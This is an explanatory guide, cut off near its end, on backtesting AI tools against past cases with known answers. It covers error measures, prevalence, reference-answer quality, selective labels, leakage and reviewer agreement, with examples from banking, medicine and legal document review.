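# Testing AI tools on past cases with known answers

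## What testing on past cases can and cannot measure

A backtest runs a tool on past cases with known answers and compares the tool's output with those answers. An organisation that wants an AI tool to sort documents, read scans or pick out suspicious payments usually has an archive of such cases, because its staff have done the same work by hand for years. Running the tool on the archive is cheap and puts nobody at risk. The meaning of the results is less obvious, because it depends on where the old answers came from and how people will use the tool.

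### A worked example

Suppose a city council has 1,000 archived files. Staff have read every one and marked 100 as containing a safety complaint. The council runs an AI tool on the same files without giving it the staff's marks, and the tool flags 120. Staff had marked 80 of those 120.

| | Staff marked a complaint | Staff marked no complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the file | 80 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
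| Tool does not flag it | 20 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Assume for now that the staff were right every time. A false positive is then a harmless file that the tool flags, and a false negative is a real complaint that it misses. The usual measures all come from these four cells:

- Prevalence is the share of cases that truly have the feature: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
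- Recall is the share of the real complaints that the tool finds: 80 of 100, or 80%. Medicine calls this sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of the harmless files that the tool correctly leaves alone: 860 of 900, or about 96%.
- Precision is the share of the tool's flags that are correct: 80 of 120, or about 67%.

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it comes to 0.73. The formula leaves out the 860 true negatives and weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit the council. If a missed complaint can get somebody hurt and a false alarm takes five minutes to read, the council should look at recall directly.

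Plain accuracy, the share of all files that the tool gets right, is 94% in this example. That is only four percentage points above the 90% that a tool would score if it never flagged anything.

Precision also depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose the tool keeps the same recall and specificity, but only 2% of next year's files contain a complaint. In 1,000 files it would find 16 of the 20 complaints and raise about 44 false alarms. Precision would drop from 67% to about 27%, meaning nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

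### Three kinds of known answer

The reference answer is the human analysis or later-confirmed fact that the backtest counts as correct. In the table, it is the staff's marks. Reference answers in archives vary widely in quality, so the same 80% recall can mean quite different things.

The best answer to test against is a fact that somebody confirmed later, such as a biopsy result or a proven fraud. Matching it shows that the tool was right, and it also allows a fair comparison with the people who used to do the job. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, researchers compared a ChatGPT model with two experienced intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain after a burst aneurysm. Each patient either developed the complication or did not, so the researchers could score the doctors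 as well as the model. In the main analysis, the model did no worse than the specialists at telling the two groups of patients apart. It also gave false reassurance less often, but the researchers attributed this to its tendency to rate patients as higher risk, which reduced false negatives but increased false positives.

Confirmed facts mostly exist for cases that somebody investigated. Doctors seldom biopsy a patient who looks healthy, and a fraudulent claim that nobody caught is recorded as honest. If the tool flags that claim, the backtest wrongly counts it as a false positive.

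Many tasks have no definitive test like a biopsy, so the known answers are expert judgements. For example, experts decide whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit, and a tool that agrees with them reads documents roughly as they do. Experts often disagree with each other, which limits how much any score against their judgements can mean. The score also depends on what the experts are asked. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics where a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text) had advised the clinician. They found that the advice fully or mostly matched local guidelines in 1,455 cases (99%), but they also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 cases. At least 101 cases therefore passed the guideline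 check despite containing a potentially harmful recommendation, and a test of guideline agreement alone would have missed them.

The weakest reference answer is a past decision, such as an insurer's refusal of a claim or a caseworker's decision to close a file. Agreement shows only that the tool would have done what the organisation did. If adjusters wrongly refused a certain type of claim, a tool that copies them scores better than one that would have paid. The physicians on the Kenyan panel also reviewed the notes clinicians had written before they asked for advice, and identified safety concerns in 547 of the 1,469 records, or 37%. Scoring the tool by its agreement with those notes would have penalised it for some of its most useful corrections.

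Past decisions are the easiest answers to get because archives are full of them, so testers are constantly tempted to treat them as facts. They are a reasonable choice when consistency is the only aim, as in routing letters to the department that has always handled them.

### Where the practice comes from

Banks were comparing their risk forecasts with actual results before regulators required it. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made this comparison a supervisory test. Each day a bank estimates its value-at-risk, here the loss that its trading positions should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The bank then counts "exceptions", days when the loss was bigger than the estimate. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three. Up to four exceptions put the bank in a green zone. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where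 the supervisor asks questions and may raise the bank's capital requirement. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where the model is almost certainly faulty.

The Committee used three zones because it knew the test was weak. No single threshold reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. By the Committee's own calculations, a perfectly accurate model has five or more exceptions in 250 trading days about 11% of the time, by chance alone. A higher threshold would let more inaccurate models through. If supervisors rejected only models with seven or more exceptions, they would still have a 37.5% chance of accepting a model that covers 97% of days instead of the intended 99%. The Basle Committee now lists the document as superseded, but the same arithmetic applies to a test on 250 archived files.

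Even a bank's daily profit is an imperfect reference answer for testing its risk forecasts. It includes fees, which can hide a bad risk model, and the results of trades made after the bank calculated the forecast. The Committee therefore urged banks to develop the ability to compare the forecast with both the actual result and the result they would have had if they had not changed their positions.

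When a language model is tested today on a 2019 case, its training data may have included the outcome. This problem, called contamination, could not arise in the 1996 procedure because the bank made its forecast before the trading result existed.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7, the April 2011 supervisory guidance that people usually cite on testing bank models in the United States. The new guidance keeps backtesting as one form of "outcomes analysis", the comparison of a model's outputs with what really happened. It also mentions out-of-time testing, which means testing a model on data from a different period than the data used to build it. The guidance is not enforceable, and it explicitly excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic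 AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. Despite the title, it deals with the AI that banks use in ordinary business, such as fraud detection and customer service. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for such systems, and the framework creates no enforceable requirements. So a US bank that backtests a language model is using a sensible method, but one taken from guidance that does not formally cover its tool.

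Medicine has much the same procedure, called retrospective validation, in which researchers run a tool on stored scans or records and compare its output with the diagnosis on file. Evidence from later stages of testing is scarce. HealthDay (2026) reported on a study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study, and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

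### What other tests add

A backtest measures the tool's output but not what people do with it. Three other kinds of test get closer to real use, and each costs more than the one before.

| Test | Cases | Do staff see the output? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Past | No | Compares several tools or versions on identical cases, including rare ones and ones whose outcome took years to appear |
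| Silent trial | Live | No | Shows the output on today's mix of cases, before anyone knows the result |
| Supervised pilot | Live | Yes, and a person makes each decision | Shows what staff accept, ignore or overrule |
| Randomised trial | Live | Yes, in a group picked by chance | Shows whether the tool changes the final result |

A silent trial runs the tool on live cases without letting its output affect any decision. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a London children's hospital, covering 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The system predicted each child's length of stay on admission, and the researchers later compared the prediction with the actual stay. The answers could not have been in the model's training data, because the stays had not yet happened. Clinicians could not see the predictions,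 so the trial could not measure how a ward would use them.

Measuring how staff respond to a tool's advice requires letting them see it. The Kenyan review covered a period of live use in which clinicians could read the advice and choose whether to follow it, much as in a supervised pilot. In 62% of the consultations, they changed nothing in response. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared fully or partly in the final record. Tests on old files could not have produced either figure. The review had no comparison group, so it could not show how the same patients would have fared without the tool.

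The same team then tested a later version in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the outputs behind the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Those ratings did not measure whether clinicians followed the advice or whether patients did better. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the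 tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect.

The tool may still be useful. Failures were rarer than the researchers expected, so the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, and the clinicians with the tool did write better notes and treatment plans. Other trials have found large effects on the people using a tool. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through test cases, and those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. That trial measured students' answers, while the Kenyan one measured patients' health, which is much harder to change. Nobody could have inferred either result from the quality of the model's output alone.

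A backtest is often worth running before a randomised trial, because trials can be large and slow. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, according to estimates the Kenyan researchers report. Their trial ended in July 2025 and appeared in print in June 2026, and language models can change a lot in that time. An organisation can rerun a backtest every time the supplier changes the model. Poor results on past cases are also a good reason not to try a tool on live ones.

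### The steps in order

Before running anything, the organisation should write down what score would be good enough. The British government's cross-departmental testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, puts this at the planning stage, with required precision and recall or a maximum acceptable error rate as examples. A target that somebody picks after seeing the results tends to be one that the tool has met. The test itself then has six steps:

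1. Choose the cases. They should resemble the work the tool will do, and each file should contain only what was available at the time of the original decision.
2. Fix the answers. Decide whether the reference answer is a confirmed fact, an expert judgement or a past decision, and settle any doubtful ones before anybody sees the tool's output. Reviewers who have seen it may drift towards it.
3. Check for contamination. If the model met these cases or their outcomes in training, a high score may reflect memory.
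4. Calculate. Fill in the two-by-two table, work out the error rates and attach a margin of error to each.
5. Judge whether the result will transfer to new cases. Prevalence may have changed since the archive was made, along with the forms, the rules and the people who fill them in.
6. Spot-check. Once the tool is live, have people review a random sample of its output, including the files it did not flag, because that is where the missed complaints will be.

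## Choosing the past cases and rebuilding each file

A backtest score applies only to cases like the ones in the test. The organisation should therefore start by describing the cases the tool will handle in use, which statisticians call the target population. For the council that wants to find safety complaints, "incoming correspondence" is too vague. The tool might read everything that arrives, or only what the front desk passes on after removing junk mail. The correspondence might include scanned handwriting or letters in Polish. A "case" could be one letter or the whole file on an address. Each of these details affects how common complaints are and how hard they are to spot.

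Next, the council needs a complete list of the past cases that fit the description. A register of everything received is better than a tidied folder, because files usually go missing from folders for a reason, such as the case going to the lawyers or the scan being unreadable. A computer should then draw cases from the list at random, with the same chance for each. People choosing by hand tend to pick the cases they remember, and taking the latest 500 files may produce mostly winter boiler failures. The number of cases to draw depends on the margin of error the council can accept.

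If staff adjust the tool's instructions on some archived files and test it on others, they should keep related cases, such as two letters about the same broken stairwell, in the same group. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested models that predict the outcomes of claims in the UK Employment Tribunal. Their 33,158 claims came from only 13,253 judgments, so they never put claims from the same judgment in both the training set and the test set. Cases of repeated fraud by one company should also be kept together.

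### Extra rare cases, and the weights that undo them

Random sampling is inefficient when the feature is rare. If 2% of files contain a complaint, a random sample of 500 will include about ten such files, and a recall figure based on ten files is too imprecise to be of much use. Testers often add positive cases to the sample. This does little harm to recall or specificity, but it inflates precision, which rises with the share of positive cases.

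Take a tool with recall of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95, and run it on 1,000 cases:

| | Half the cases are positive | 2% of the cases are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 20 |
| True positives | 450 | 18 |
| Negative cases | 500 | 980 |
| False positives | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 450 ÷ 475 = 95% | 18 ÷ 67 = 27% |

The tool and its error rates are the same in both columns. A supplier's claim of 95% precision on a half-and-half test set may be correct, but it is almost no guide to the tool's precision in the council's work.

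If the council knows how it drew the sample, it can correct the figure with weights. A weight is the number of archived cases that one test case stands for. Suppose staff marked 1,000 of the archive's 50,000 files as complaints, and the council draws 500 marked files and 500 unmarked ones. Each marked file in the sample then stands for two files in the archive, and each unmarked file stands for 98. If the tool flags 450 of the marked files and 25 of the unmarked ones, the weighted counts are 900 and 2,450, which brings precision back to 27%.

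Large weights make the results sensitive to small changes in the sample. With 20 false positives in the sample instead of 25, precision would have been 31%. Large weights also multiply the staff's mistakes. If a second reading found one real complaint among the 500 unmarked files, and the tool had missed it too, that letter would count as 98 missed complaints in the archive, and the tool's estimated recall would drop from 90% to 82%.

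The same method works for other groups of cases (strata), such as different types of case, or easy and hard ones. Suppose handwritten letters are 10% of the archive, but the council makes them half of the test so that it has enough of them to judge the tool's performance. Recall is 95% on typed letters and 60% on handwritten ones. If complaints are equally common in both, recall on the real mix is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or 91.5%. The council should still report the 60%, because the average hides the fact that the tool misses 40% of complaints from people who write by hand.

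Weighting the cases requires a figure from outside the test set for how common the feature is. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns medical students that a test set built by collecting positives and negatives separately cannot supply one. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* describes one way to get the figure and check the correction. The researchers had a set of breast scans in which cancers were overrepresented, as well as every examination from 2017. They restored the true ratio in two ways, by duplicating healthy scans and by weighting, and compared both results with the complete year. An organisation with one fully reviewed year of files can do the same.

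### Why clear-cut cases flatter a tool

Weighting cannot make up for a kind of case that the testers left out. Suppose the council builds its test from 500 letters about collapsed ceilings and 500 about library opening hours. Nearly any tool would score very well, because the test leaves out hard cases, such as a letter from a tenant who spends two pages on a rent dispute and mentions a smell of gas in the last line.

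Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with an invented test for bacterial infection. In the first study, the infected patients come from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and the healthy ones from its orthopaedic clinic, and sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the second, the patients come from the general population, where many are borderline, and sensitivity drops to 72% and specificity to 92%.

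Suppose 10% of the patients a family doctor tests have a bacterial infection. If the doctor corrects for this prevalence, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's sensitivity and specificity, but 50% using the second's. The correction doesn't remove the error because the first study's sensitivity and specificity were wrong for these patients.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also ran simulations that held the share of people with the disease at 20%. When many people were close to the line between sick and healthy, the simulated test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

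Test sets can become too easy by accident. This often happens when people discard the files on which two reviewers disagreed, because those are the borderline cases. Suppliers' test sets deserve particular suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) warns that they may contain too many scans with obvious disease, or scans taken under unusually good conditions. The positive and negative cases should come from the same stream of work, including the difficult ones.

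### Cases where nobody learned the outcome

Even a random sample of past cases can give misleading results when the archive has answers for only some of them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its usual name and used bail as the example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Defendants kept in jail have no outcome to test against, and judges did not choose them at random.

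D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into the same problem while consulting for a small-loans company. If the model recommended refusing someone whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment records showed which of them was right. But applicants the officer had refused never received a loan, so there were no repayment records to check when the model recommended approving them.

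One option is to report the tool's default rate as a range, since the archive doesn't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. The tool would approve 500 of those 600, of whom 25 defaulted, plus another 100 whom the officers refused. If all 100 would have repaid, the tool's default rate is 4%. If none would have, it is 21%. The archive cannot narrow this range, which widens with every refused applicant the tool would accept. A backtest is therefore much more informative about a tool that is stricter than the staff than about one that is more lenient.

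Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested comparing the tool with the most lenient decision-makers, who leave the fewest outcomes unknown. This works only if lenient and strict decision-makers see similar cases. D'Amour reports a tighter method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, which pools the records from a randomised trial of two human-run processes, such as officers with and without AI advice. It still gives a range rather than a single estimate for a tool that decides alone.

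#### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors knew about this problem long before computer scientists did. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein wrote about it in 1978, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a way to correct for it in 1983. In medicine it is called verification bias, and it occurs when researchers confirm the diagnosis for only some patients, usually the ones who already looked ill. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a prostate cancer study in which 145 of 1,000 men met the criteria for an ultrasound and biopsy, but 54 of the 145 never had them.

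An invented example shows how the Begg and Greenes correction works. A tool flags 100 of 1,000 archived scans. Doctors had biopsied 80 of the flagged patients and found cancer in 60. They had biopsied only 90 of the 900 patients the tool did not flag, and found cancer in three. Among the biopsied patients, the tool caught 60 of 63 cancers, a recall of 95%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. This gives an estimated 75 cancers among the 100 flagged patients (three quarters) and 30 among the other 900 (one in 30), so the corrected recall is 75 of 105, or 71%.

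This method assumes that, within each group, doctors chose whom to biopsy more or less by chance. That is hard to believe in a backtest, because the doctors never saw the tool's output and went by symptoms and family history. If they biopsied the most worrying of the 900 unflagged patients, fewer than one in thirty of the rest have cancer, and 71% may understate the tool's performance. A newer method, multiple imputation, fills in each missing diagnosis several times using everything in the patient's record. It still assumes that the record contains whatever influenced the doctors' choices, and de Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can check this from the data.

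The size of the bias is hard to predict. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a needle test for breast cancer, the Begg and Greenes correction lowered the sensitivity estimate from 97% to 86%. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a prostate screening study, correction barely changed the estimates.

Some researchers use a weaker check for patients who didn't get the main test. In an elbow injury study, patients whose movement test suggested a fracture got an X-ray, while most of the others got a phone call a week or so later. The original researchers treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients in the phone group had been X-rayed anyway, against the study plan. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to recalculate how reliably a normal movement test ruled out a fracture, and the result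 was below the 97% that doctors wanted. They advise reporting results separately for each kind of check.

#### When the ranking reverses

Leaving out a group of patients can do more harm than making the score less precise. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models predicted which patients would then need a stent or bypass. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needed one of these procedures above a random patient who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

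Among the catheterised patients, the models scored a respectable 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then tested the models on 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, checking the predictions against serious cardiac events over the next 30 days. The scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which means the models tended to rank patients in more danger below those in less.

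This happens because doctors order an invasive test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease. A model that is given only the ECG learns this association, which doesn't hold for patients who weren't tested.

The two scores measure slightly different things, since a cardiac event within 30 days is only a rough stand-in for a missed diagnosis. That difference is unlikely to explain the reversal, because models that the team trained on types of heart attack visible on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and the same outcome. Reweighting offers limited help. In the team's simulations, weights based on the model's own input did not prevent the reversal. Only weights that included the doctors' extra information did,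 and an archive seldom holds all of that information.

#### Finding the missing answers

The most reliable remedy is to check a random sample of the cases whose answers are unknown. An insurer can investigate some of the claims it paid without question, and a council can reread some of the files it closed. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) covers how to choose which extra cases to check when each answer takes a lot of time or money to get, so that every batch reduces the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

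Some past cases have no knowable answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered, mostly because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because another fatal condition intervened. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery. The researchers scored their models separately on the two groups, using real outcomes where they were known and agreement with the experts where they were not. Models with similar AUROC on the known outcomes gave substantially different chances of recovery for the unknown group. Agreement with an expert's guess is weak evidence, but a single combined score would have hidden this difference.

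### Rebuilding the file as it stood

After choosing the cases, the tester has to restore each file to its state on the day of the original decision. This means establishing the decision date for every case and the date each document was written, which may be long after the events it describes. The tester then removes anything written after the decision date. Where staff have overwritten a field, the old value may survive in a backup or a change log. If it does not, the field is suspect and the tester should leave it out.

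A case file rebuilt from a court judgment can easily reveal the outcome. Many judgments have a section headed "facts" that looks like neutral background, but the judge wrote it after hearing the case and picked the facts that support the result. Even a phrase such as "claimant failed to" reveals the outcome. Watson and colleagues used short summaries of judgments, written by a language model that was told to leave the outcome out. At least one of two legal reviewers still found revealing language in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, or 26%.

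Medical records can leak the answer more subtly, through entries dated before the diagnosis. For example, a doctor who suspects cancer may order a biopsy, which puts the order in the file days before the diagnosis. Whether the order belongs in the test depends on when the tool will run. If the tool will read the scan before any doctor does, the test file must leave out the order and the note explaining it, but if the tool will run after the biopsy request, the order can stay.

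File names that reveal the outcome are easy to overlook. A language model can get the answer from a folder called "refused_2021" or a scan titled "fraud referral". A file's thickness can also hint at the outcome, since investigated cases collect more paper.

Later corrections are a problem because most databases store only the current value. An insurer's "cause of loss" field may have read "theft" on the day of the claim and "staged theft" a year later. An export made today contains only "staged theft", with no sign that the field changed.

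Rebuilding can also leave the tool with less information than the human had, since the loan officer met the applicant and the judge heard the witnesses. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues found in 2021 that models predicting European Court of Human Rights cases did worse on documents from before the judgment than on text from the judgments. Watson and colleagues note that some of that drop may come from missing information, not only from removing leaks. Testers should record what they know to be missing, so that readers don't blame the tool for errors caused by an incomplete file.

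### How common leaks are

Leaks are common in published research. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reviews that had checked machine learning studies for errors, and counted 294 papers with leaks across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

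These totals are not an error rate for science, because the list includes only fields where somebody looked and found problems, and for many of them it does not give the number of papers checked. The list also includes errors other than leaks in the file. Some researchers let test cases influence the training, and others tested on a different population from the one their conclusions were about.

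Law has an especially poor record. Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed studies of legal judgment prediction in 2023 and argued that relatively few actually predicted future judgments. The Princeton list records problems in 156 of the 171 papers reviewed (91%), including inputs that the models should not have had and information from after the decision. Anyone who reads that an AI predicts court rulings with high accuracy should first ask what text it was given.

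Kapoor and Narayanan also reworked four papers on predicting civil wars, all of which had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One paper used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the papers. Reading the papers would not have revealed any of the errors, which is a good reason to ask a supplier for sample input files and not just a report.

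### A short test for leaks

The test needs no access to the inside of the tool:

1. List every field or phrase that might come from after the decision or point to its result.
2. Run the tool on the complete files, then on the same files with the suspect parts masked. A large fall in the score means the tool was relying on them.
3. Run it on the suspect parts alone. A good score here means that they contain much of the answer.

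Watson and colleagues did all of this with a simple model based on three-word phrases. They asked DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to pick out the phrases likely to reveal the outcome, and it picked 200 of 5,000. They scored the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for claims won, claims lost and other outcomes, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the model had | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
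| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Suspect phrases masked in the test cases | 60.85 |
| Suspect phrases masked in training as well | 61.62 |
| Suspect phrases only | 56.07 |

A small drop in score after masking suspect phrases is weak evidence that a file is clean. Masking lowered the model's score by less than 1.5 points, but using the suspect phrases alone gave a score of 56, while legal experts who read the same summaries and claim descriptions as the models scored about 51. Both results can be true because the text is repetitive. When the obvious phrases are removed, the model uses other wording that carries the same signal, and some of that wording may be leaked too.

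The list of suspect phrases can also miss some that leak the outcome and include others that don't. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate checked 30 of the phrases, DeepSeek agreed with the professor on 53% and with the candidate on 67%. DeepSeek had marked "unauthorised deduction from", which is how people in Britain normally describe a claim for unpaid wages when they file it. Masking that phrase removes legitimate information and makes the leak look bigger than it is.

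A useful cross-check is to have people mark the files that seem to reveal the outcome, then score the tool on the rest. All but one of the standard models that Watson and colleagues compared did better on claims with revealing language, so the score on claims without it is safer to quote. Neither check will catch an outcome that the model learned in training or looks up on the web, because that leak is not in the file.

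## Establishing the correct answer for each case

A carefully rebuilt file is of little use if its recorded answer is wrong. The people who gave the archived answers worked to a deadline and did not expect their decisions to be used to test software. Some of their answers are mistakes. In other cases, a competent person could defend either of two answers, and a tool loses marks for giving the one that was not recorded.

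### A merger review done again

In American lawsuits and government investigations, lawyers often have to hand over every document relevant to a request. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, revisited a completed document review. The US Department of Justice had asked for documents about Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. For about four months, 225 lawyers worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, to review 1.6 million items, at a cost of $13.6 million.

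About two years later, two new teams, each with five experienced reviewers, read the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. A senior Verizon lawyer then settled the teams' disagreements on 1,487 documents. Separately, two companies ran their document-sorting software on about 1.8 million documents from the case. In the table, raw agreement is the share of documents on which both sides gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa adjusts that share for the agreement expected by chance.

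| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original review and Team A | 75.6% | 0.16 |
| Original review and Team B | 72.0% | 0.15 |
| Team A and Team B | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Original review and both teams after the senior lawyer's rulings | 79.8% | 0.20 |
| Original review and System C | 83.2% | 0.25 |
| Original review and System D | 83.6% | 0.29 |

The new review teams often disagreed with the original lawyers. Of the 488 sampled documents that the lawyers had marked relevant, Team A marked 49% relevant and Team B 54%. The new teams also marked more documents relevant overall. Team A marked 24% of the sample and Team B 29%, compared with 10% in the original review.

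Both software systems matched the original decisions better than either new team did, and Roitblat and colleagues concluded that such software could reasonably replace a human review. That conclusion is fair if the alternative is a second human review, but the result does not show that the software found the right documents. The researchers doubted that anyone could say which documents were truly relevant. They also noted that software applies its rules the same way every time, which can raise its agreement with an inconsistent human standard.

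One company had used the re-reviewers' settled answers to prepare its system. Patrick Oot, the senior lawyer who settled those answers, was also one of the three researchers.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement has the same weakness as plain accuracy: a program that marked every document irrelevant would have agreed with the original review on 90% of the sample, which beats everything in the table. Kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

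kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The original review and Team A both marked 238 documents as relevant. Only the original review marked another 250, only Team A marked another 971, and neither marked the remaining 3,541.

1. Observed agreement is (238 + 3,541) ÷ 5,000, or 0.756.
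2. The original review marked 9.76% of the documents and Team A marked 24.18%. Picking at random at those rates, they would both mark 0.0976 × 0.2418 = 0.024 of the documents and both pass over 0.9024 × 0.7582 = 0.684. Chance agreement is therefore 0.708.
3. Kappa is (0.756 − 0.708) ÷ (1 − 0.708), or 0.16.

Kappa can fall when positives are rare, even if the readers are just as accurate. Suppose two readers each have a recall and specificity of 0.95 and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of files whatever the prevalence, but their kappa is 0.81 if half the files contain a complaint and 0.25 if only 2% do. In the second case, almost all the files contain no complaint, so the readers would agree on 87% of them by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

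The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a British government tool that sorts public comments into themes, most of which are absent from any given comment. Human annotators agreed with each other on 92% of the labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52. Verbal scales for interpreting kappa don't help much. The Department cites one in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and a stricter one in which roughly the same range is "moderate".

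It is best to report raw agreement, kappa and the full two-by-two table together. Readers can also use the table to calculate agreement on the positives alone, which is the F1 score of one reviewer measured against the other. This agreement is 28% between the original review and Team A.

None of these figures measures correctness. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that two tests can agree well and both be bad. If the comparison method does not qualify as a reference standard, the agency wants companies to write "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity", even though the arithmetic is identical.

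### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Agreement between reviewers may be low because they are making mistakes or because the question has no single right answer. More careful reading will fix the answers only in the first case.

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argued that most of the inconsistency between document reviewers is error. They first asked eleven volunteers, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, to look at 25 letter Ts and pick out the ones that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. The volunteers' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Some pairs of volunteers agreed about as often as document reviewers do, even though each T had a correct answer that they could have found with a ruler.

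Grossman and Cormack's main evidence came from a 2009 research exercise in which law students and contract lawyers labelled 49,285 documents. Participating teams could appeal against a label to a senior lawyer, who reversed 89% of the 2,976 labels they challenged. Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the reversals and sorted them into clear cases and arguable ones. An email that used "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech was clearly irrelevant to a request about destroying documents, while the relevance of one about deleting spare copies of a credit list was arguable. The senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of the sample and clearly wrong in about 5%. About 5% were arguable, although Grossman and Cormack had expected most of the disagreements to be.

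The result is probably too clear-cut, because the sample contained only labels that a team had challenged and a senior lawyer had then reversed, and both researchers had been involved in the exercise. The e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) reports that other researchers have concluded that judgements of relevance are inherently fuzzy. Grossman had also been the senior lawyer for one of the requests. When she reread the ten most contested documents without seeing her earlier rulings, she fully confirmed only five. Those ten were the hardest available, so 50% is not her general error rate, but they show that a senior reviewer can rule differently on a second reading.

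### Getting better answers

The standard remedy is independent double labelling, in which two people read the same file the tool will get and each record an answer without seeing the other person's answer, the archived answer or the tool's. If the budget doesn't cover every file, double labelling a random sample will at least show how reliable the remaining answers are.

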